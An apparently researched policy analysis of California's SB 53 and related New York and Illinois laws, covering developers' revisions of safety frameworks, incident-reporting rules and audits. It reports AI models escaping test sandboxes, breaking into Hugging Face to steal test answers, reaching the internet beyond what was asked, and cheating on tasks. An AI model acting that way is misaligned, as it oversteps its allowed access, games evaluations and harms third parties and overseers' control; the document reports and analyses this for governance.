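Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also revised their frameworks in 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, traces individual commitments through every version Zhu could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. Some commitments had become vaguer before SB 53 took effect. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally referred to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate. A 2025 revision removed the number and the dates, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has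 crossed the threshold. The same revision allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, meaning that it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do either. But the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out these abilities and chose to be cautious.

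A few days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without protections required by one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company uses the model internally on a large scale, and it lists no other condition. Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its monitors or sabotaging research.

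OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It had given this reading in the system card on release day, where it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. The company took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the description of the risk in the neighboring column, which says that a model able to bypass its controls could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, undermine the company's handling of every other risk.

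Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's position that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

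The plain wording favors the critics, since OpenAI attached the autonomy condition to the risk, not to the requirement. Another table in the framework strengthens their case a little. Its entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model reaches High in any category. If that entry covers every autonomous model with High capabilities, a cyber requirement limited to autonomous models would add very little. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because a safeguard presumably exists to address the risk listed beside it, and that risk depends on autonomy.

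OpenAI's factual defense is weaker. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The same card reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This makes the lack of a proper test more troubling, though it doesn't prove that the model could run an attack alone. OpenAI also assumed the model had dangerous cyber skills because it couldn't rule them out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't properly measure it.

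OpenAI had monitored internal use of its Codex models for five months, but only by reviewing activity after the fact. OpenAI said this would not have been adequate for a formal report on its safeguards for internal use.

California's attorney general took no public position. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The case therefore left open what counts as a developer violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had called this legally unclear before SB 53 took effect.

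The same safeguard came up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. That seems to satisfy even OpenAI's own condition for the misalignment safeguards.

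Several experts thought the models had also reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed that they had on a plain reading, but saw room for argument. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the vulnerabilities used against Hugging Face met that requirement. OpenAI did not say whether the models were Critical. It promised a technical report after a review.

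By then the pledge to halt was harder to enforce, because the framework OpenAI had named under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, contains no such pledge. The attorney general could argue that the older framework still counts, since OpenAI wrote that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". He could also invoke the ban on misleading statements, which covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, including voluntary ones.

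### Promises that a developer can rewrite

Johnston described the minimum that SB 53 requires as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a company can change its plan. Version 3.0 removed the company's promises to stop work in certain circumstances regardless of what its competitors did. It also separated what Anthropic itself would do from what it recommended for the whole industry.

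SB 53 probably didn't apply to this change, because Anthropic had named its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that fulfilled the law. Even if the pause commitments had been in that framework, the law would not have prevented the change. It would have required Anthropic to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic published both voluntarily.

Anthropic had defended SB 53 two months earlier, arguing that "the law ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". This defense has some force in the case of the pause, since Anthropic explained its decision at length and outsiders could read the old and new versions and criticize it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also supports the defense, because the dispute depended largely on the Midas Project being able to compare OpenAI's published framework with its published account of its safeguards.

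Defenders also say that rules written by developers can keep up with the technology. Anthropic has argued against writing particular technical methods into law, and OpenAI's experience with cyber testing supports this view. According to its system card, OpenAI introduced, rebuilt or expanded its cyber tests five times between April 2025 and February 2026. A legislature that had written the April tests into a statute would have been enforcing obsolete ones within months. This is a good reason to let developers update their tests, but a much weaker reason to let them drop the consequences of failing one.

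Zhu's study is the best evidence on whether developers change their promises openly. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Across eight revisions that came with an explanation, someone who read only the developer's explanation would not have learned of 64 percent of the material changes. Developers had mentioned the general type of commitment for about half of those, which leaves 30 percent of all material changes with no mention at all.

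The table gives his counts for the main developers' revisions after SB 53 took effect. It leaves out OpenAI, which had not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
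| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 54 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

Together, the five companies weakened, removed or moved 106 commitments and strengthened 41, but they also added 112, half of them in Meta's revision. Dropping a promise to pause counts the same as narrowing a promise to publish a test result, so these totals can't show whether a framework became safer overall.

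Across all the revisions that came with an explanation, developers failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Anthropic explained the removal of its pause commitments, but Zhu found that it never mentioned dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. So the defenders' claim seems to hold for the most prominent changes but not for many smaller ones.

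These figures warrant some caution because a Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models that checked a sample often disagreed with him about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, though the overall pattern remained. Zhu also draws no conclusion about the law's effect. Developers failed to identify 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to separate the law's influence from chance.

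xAI's revision raises a more direct legal question. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material modification, and Zhu found no explanation of any kind for the June 2026 version. Whether xAI broke the law depends on whether this is the document it uses to comply with SB 53, and on whether its 44 changes add up to a "material modification" of the whole framework.

Old versions of frameworks can also become unavailable. Anthropic's compliance framework includes a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company removed the three earlier texts from its website, so readers can't check the list against them. Zhu found nine cases across the industry in which a developer replaced a framework's text without changing the version number, including two with material changes. SB 53 requires developers to retain the passages they redact, but it doesn't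 require them to keep superseded frameworks public.

Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction that readers can check against the text. A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, would meet most of this requirement with little effort, although it doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones. When he tested the idea on Anthropic's next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written explanations omitted two. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven numbered revisions since version 2.0 or earlier, but not for the one that removed the pause commitments.

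## Requiring reports of dangerous incidents

Developers use frameworks to set out how they intend to deal with danger. The state should learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong, including inside a company, where outsiders can't see it. The first serious test of California's reporting requirement came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but the law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack.

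### Which events a developer must report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the four kinds in its analysis of the final bill:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
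- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer therefore has to report theft of a model or loss of control only after somebody has been hurt. Deception is the only event it might have to report before any harm occurs. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so its gaps exist in all three states.

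### Deadlines, contents and readers

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, although their laws don't take effect until 2027. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California also requires developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

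The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer learns that thieves have copied its model and plan to use it in an attack tomorrow, but nobody has yet been harmed, the theft isn't a critical safety incident. SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to call the police, though a responsible company would do so anyway. On a literal reading, even the Assembly committee's own example, a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon, wouldn't qualify until the weapon had hurt someone.

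The report can be very short. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Developers submit reports through a secure website described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can use it too, so a company that suffers an attack could report the developer whose model carried it out. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

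OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That permission also covers reports from employees, but doesn't mention the confidential summaries that large developers send to OES about risks from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena criticize state limits on sharing such summaries because they may contain the information that matters most to national security.

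Because individual reports stay confidential, the public will depend on the yearly summary that OES must send the legislature and governor from 2027. That summary could be hard to interpret. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* counted only five companies that SB 53 would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The law requires the summary to be anonymous, but with so few companies, almost any detail could identify the one involved. If the summary reports no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing went wrong or nothing met the definition.

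### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for anyone to download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to measure the models' full ability, and had confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and looked for the test's answers in a real company's systems. OpenAI had told them to hack, but had not told them to do this.

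KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. In late July it was still unclear whether the models had taken customer or partner data. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

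This delay matters because a developer's 15 days begin when it discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't notice what its models are doing has nothing to report. Even under a 72-hour rule, the state would have received a report only after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The attack clearly falls outside the categories that require harm. The models escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the deception category, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena think the attack may have met some but doubt it met all three.

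It is uncertain whether the models deceived OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating, but they may only have been using every available means to solve the task they were given. Arnold and Llerena note that public accounts don't establish whether the models tried to hide what they were doing. A model that bypasses restrictions openly might subvert a developer's controls without deceiving anyone.

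The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't protect OpenAI, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, its designers didn't anticipate an attack on a real business. KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. An earlier case at Anthropic fits the exclusion better. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did, then went further than the researcher had asked and found a way to reach the wider internet. The exclusion would cover the requested escape but might not cover the model's access to the wider internet.

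Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and an intrusion with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties. But there is a reasonable argument that the condition was met. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. The condition also requires evidence of increased risk, not of a catastrophe. If OpenAI's own review placed the models at its Critical level, the company would struggle to deny that they had demonstrated such a risk.

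State officials took the narrower view, saying the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Under either reading, the rule is circular. To know whether it must report, a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and what the episode implies about catastrophic risk. An investigation would often try to answer those same questions, and the state can't help if it doesn't know about the event.

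### How the harm requirement entered the law

An earlier version of SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed on July 16, 2025, would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if no one was hurt. They would also have had to report loss of control if it damaged property or cost someone money, and deception by a model even without evidence that it increased catastrophic risk.

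The July draft would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because investigating and repairing a break-in costs money and the draft set no minimum amount of damage. OpenAI could have disputed whether such costs counted as damage to "rights in money or property", but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the attack.

The change came about a week before the legislature sent the bill to the governor. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on September 2 and September 5, and San Francisco Public Press dates the injury requirement for stolen weights to September 5. The Assembly committee's September 11 analysis listed the change among many amendments made "to address opposition concerns" and described it as a limit to incidents "that actually result in harm".

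Senator Wiener, the bill's author, told legislators little about the harm requirement. In *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), CalMatters' transcript of the September 11 hearing, he goes through the main amendments, including the new revenue threshold and the $1 million penalty, without mentioning the harm requirement. A representative of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had been involved in individual edits and why, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". The record therefore shows when the requirement appeared but not who asked for it.

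Wiener's public description of the duty hardly changed. At a July hearing that CalMatters transcribed, he gave loss of control, biological weapon threats and major cyberattacks as examples of reportable incidents. His press release on the California Senate website gives much the same examples. The release must describe a later version of the bill, because it says reports go to OES, and earlier versions sent them to the attorney general. Under the final text, however, a loss of control or a major cyberattack is reportable only if it also causes the required harm or meets the conditions for deception.

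### Arguments for a narrow trigger

The best argument for a narrow definition is that AI models misbehave often, and mostly in small ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena. Suppose a developer runs two million agent sessions a day for its own work, and a model deceives its monitor in one of every 200,000. The July draft would have required ten reports a day, or about 3,650 a year, from that company alone. Under earlier versions of the bill, the reports would have gone to California's Department of Justice. The department expected to need eight staff positions for all its work under the law, at about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Its staff could easily have missed a few important reports among thousands of minor ones.

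This is a good reason to require developers to report deception only when it has some degree of seriousness, but it doesn't justify waiting for an injury before they must report stolen weights or a model that has escaped their control. Those events should be rare, and if they aren't, the state has more reason to know about them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also objected to the deadline and penalties, telling the Assembly committee that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days and that a $1 million fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The objection to the deadline is fairly weak, because the law requires only a brief statement and lets the developer amend it. The concern about penalties is more serious when the definition is unclear, since a company can't easily comply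 with a duty it can't interpret. The September amendments didn't solve this problem. They narrowed the deception category by adding a condition about catastrophic risk, a term that another trade group, Chamber of Progress, had already called "vague and overreaching", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Confidentiality is also a real concern. A report might describe a weakness that the developer hasn't yet repaired, and the trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might try to steal sensitive material from OES. These risks are a reason to keep initial reports short, store them securely and strictly limit access to them, but not to wait until somebody has been hurt before telling the state about a stolen model.

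### Arguments for reporting before harm

The clearest drawback of the harm requirement is that it delays reports of stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Suppose thieves copy a model in March and use it in an attack in November. On a literal reading of SB 53, the developer needn't report the theft until November, and then only if it learns that its model was involved. Officials would lose eight months to warn likely targets or look for the thieves.

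Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, made a similar point to the newspaper, calling the theft of weights "a huge, huge red flag". She preferred New York's bill, which then required a report if an incident provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill covered stolen or escaped models and models that acted without a user's request, and it didn't require deception. New York dropped this wording when it aligned its law with California's SB 53, and so adopted the harm requirement too.

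Arnold and Llerena add that a report is least useful after a disaster. The government would already know about an attack that killed dozens of people, but might never hear about a near miss inside a company. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain a model, and that other developers could have had such failures without disclosing them. Meta disclosed a breakout soon afterwards.

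### Voluntary disclosures and calls to amend the law

Anthropic disclosed a breakout around the same time as Meta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. None of these events triggered SB 53's reporting duty. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

OpenAI made its own request on August 21, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The incidents it described were "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The request was a notable change of position, since OpenAI hadn't supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

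OpenAI's proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it seems too closely modeled on that incident. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The proposal wouldn't cover that escape if the model didn't break into anyone else's systems. It also wouldn't cover the theft of OpenAI's own model weights.

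Some observers questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said new requirements could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. His concern about competition applies much more to continuous monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than to a duty to send the state a short report.

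No amendment to SB 53's reporting rules appears to have passed by early December 2026. The legislature was in the last days of its session when OpenAI made its request. Wiener had told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, but in September, according to Pho, he said Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom's order later that month revived parts of the vetoed bill. The agencies may recommend broader incident reporting, but the statute defines a critical safety incident, so changing the definition will take another bill. Lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for "comprehensive" safeguards, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. In November, Ziosi's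 list of what California needed to do still included getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but the threshold is much lower. A single death is enough, as is serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and certain violations of fundamental rights also count.

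The code of practice that accompanies the act goes further for companies that sign it. Their deadline is two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a major cybersecurity breach, ten if someone dies and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is injured. The attack on Hugging Face fits this category far better than anything in SB 53. Signatories must also send updates until an incident is resolved, then a final report, whereas a California developer only has to submit one short statement.

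Without a better domestic reporting rule, American officials might have to learn about an American developer's incident from European authorities. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows those authorities to share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements.

### What a better clause would cover

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. These would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also qualify.

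This approach would catch far more of the events that matter, but "unexpected" is hard to enforce because a researcher might find something unexpected every day. Arnold and Llerena would let a state agency refine the categories through regulations, and drop events from the list once people understand them well. OES has no such power now. SB 53 lets it write regulations that recognize an equally strict federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's, but not regulations that expand the definition of an incident.

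The table applies four versions of the rule to different events. The entries are probable results, since no court has interpreted any of these texts.

| Event | SB 53 as signed | July 2025 draft | OpenAI's August 2026 wording | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes a test and breaks into another company | Probably not reportable | Reportable if the victim's costs count as damage | Reportable | Reportable |
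| A model escapes and posts online, with no damage | Probably not reportable | Reportable only if it deceived the developer | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt yet | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its monitor during a routine internal task | Not reportable without evidence of greater catastrophic risk | Reportable | Not reportable | Perhaps in a periodic report |

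A workable clause could combine the clearest parts of these versions. It would require developers to report whenever someone steals or alters a frontier model's weights, and whenever a model goes beyond the environment or permissions its developer set and reaches external systems. They would have to report these events regardless of whether anyone was injured, what the model intended or whether the event happened during a test. Developers could summarize minor deception by their models every few months, which would prevent the excessive number of reports that the July draft might have produced.

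Deadlines could also come in two stages. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and a detailed account once the incident is over. The time limit should start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If it started only when the developer was certain, the developer could delay reporting by taking longer to investigate.

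Arnold and Llerena want the detailed account to contain much more than SB 53 now requires, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long the developer took to notice the breach, when it warned the victim and whether it had seen similar behavior before. They would also give the state power to investigate when a company's answers are incomplete. Earlier incidents could matter a great deal in OpenAI's case, since The Next Web reports that the company's agents had been involved in another breakout, lasting months, before they attacked Hugging Face. Even if SB 53 had required a report on the attack, OpenAI could have left out the earlier breakout.

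## Checking developers' claims through audits, state offices and whistleblowers

Nearly everything California learns about a frontier developer under SB 53 comes from the developer. The company writes its framework, summarizes its own tests and decides whether an incident is reportable. Illinois will have outside auditors check part of this from 2028, and New York has set up an office to supervise developers. It is too early to judge the audits or the office. California and Illinois also protect certain employees who report dangers, while New York relies on an older law for that. The most useful evidence about compulsory AI audits comes from a New York City law on hiring software, which deals with a very different risk.

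### What an Illinois auditor must examine

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. Section 10, which contains most of what Illinois took from SB 53, requires developers to follow a published framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

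The auditor therefore has to compare what the company did with what it promised. If a framework calls for certain tests before release, the auditor would look for the results, their dates and the decision to release the model. The ban on misleading statements extends the audit to what the company says about its models. If a system card describes a model as unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor would need to see whether the company's own results support that.

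The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections of the act, so an auditor needn't decide whether a developer wrongly failed to report an incident. Oddly, Illinois holds federal rules to a stricter standard. A developer may comply with the act by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require outside audits that cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York makes audits a condition for accepting federal rules.

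A more basic limit is that the auditor measures each company against its own promises. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures, and an auditor would have to decide what that requires. TechNet's complaint about subjective determinations is partly justified here, but much of the problem comes from the frameworks, because auditors could check for specific safeguards if companies promised them.

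An audit could have helped with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which outsiders had to argue about one row of a published table. An auditor could have asked OpenAI for its substitute tests for autonomy and its records of the release decision. But the auditor's findings might have come many months after the February release, and by July OpenAI was already testing more capable models.

The first Illinois audits will also take time. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who starts in January 2028 will have no past year of compliance with the framework to review. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

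### Who the auditors are and who sees their reports

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the act doesn't limit how long they can work together or specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest. In a market with perhaps five customers, an auditor who wants to be hired again has an obvious reason to be lenient.

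Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors, but Illinois has no such board for AI auditors.

It isn't clear who will do the work, either. In a column titled *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which American accountants use for audits of financial statements. Those standards can guide how an auditor collects evidence and documents conclusions, but they can't determine whether a safeguard against a deceptive model is adequate. The act does require auditors to have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. Illinois left almost 18 months between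 signing the act and starting the audits, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers already advise developers to look for candidate auditors.

Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to read these on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make sense for details that would help someone steal a model, but they could make a critical finding harder to support later. Even restricted access is better than relying on a company's goodwill. Ben Snyder of Encode said in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that outside researchers looking into the attack on Hugging Face got limited information and only a few days.

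Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version, so they could learn that an auditor found a deviation without learning exactly what it was. Under another clause, public records requests do not cover any unredacted reports that officials hold, so the legislature apparently expected them to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

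### How SB 53 lost its audit clause

California's legislature had twice considered requiring audits before Illinois adopted them. SB 1047 required them, and so did SB 53 until September 2025, when amendments meant to satisfy opponents removed the requirement.

San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who shaped those amendments. The Senate Rules Committee gave the newspaper letters from dozens of organizations and companies, but no direct communications with Senator Wiener or his staff. Wiener's staff acknowledged that he had discussions with TechNet and that Anthropic gave "technical assistance". This doesn't prove that either one wanted the audits removed. TechNet objected to audits in Illinois the following year, while Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois act, according to Malackowski and Malackowski.

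### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 addresses discrimination in hiring and applies to ordinary employers, but it is the nearest tested precedent for SB 315 because it requires independent, published audits of AI systems. Employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must obtain a bias audit every year, post it and notify candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Enforcement began in July 2023.

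The main result of a bias audit is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a lower ratio.

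For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant could find. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice. The researchers couldn't treat a missing audit or notice as a violation, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs does. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be breaking the law, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Bommasani and colleagues warned California about this "null compliance."

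Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggested that employers' discretion could also explain the result. An employer with a bad score could conclude that the law didn't apply to it and post nothing.

The city's enforcers did little better than the students. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints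 and checked compliance. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city agreed to most of the review's 13 recommendations. Neither study measured whether hiring had become fairer.

### Which of the city's mistakes Illinois repeats

SB 315 mostly avoids the problem of silence. Its coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are less open to interpretation than the role of human judgment in hiring. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, and Illinois will publish a list of those that do, so officials will know which developers to expect audit reports from. A developer still calculates how much computing power it used in training, so an unlisted company could claim to be below the threshold. But officials can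 write to each of the few companies that might be covered, which New York City could hardly do with every employer.

Illinois also handles audit results better than New York City does. Local Law 144 left audits scattered across employers' websites, whereas Illinois requires developers to send theirs to two state bodies. The emergency management agency may need outside help to understand the audits, and it can charge developers for the cost of administering the act.

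Like New York City's law, however, SB 315 does little about a bad audit result. A New York employer can keep using a tool with a poor impact ratio, and an Illinois developer can keep offering a model after an auditor has criticized its safeguards. The audit doesn't stop a release, though the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer broke its own framework.

New York City's audits report an impact ratio, which has a fixed formula, so readers can compare one employer's tool with another's. The Illinois audits will be harder to compare because they check each frontier developer against its own framework. Two developers could both receive clean reports even if one's framework is much stricter than the other's. A developer that receives a critical report could also loosen its framework before the next audit, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

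### New York's oversight office

New York assigned a regulator to check developers' claims. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, puts the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

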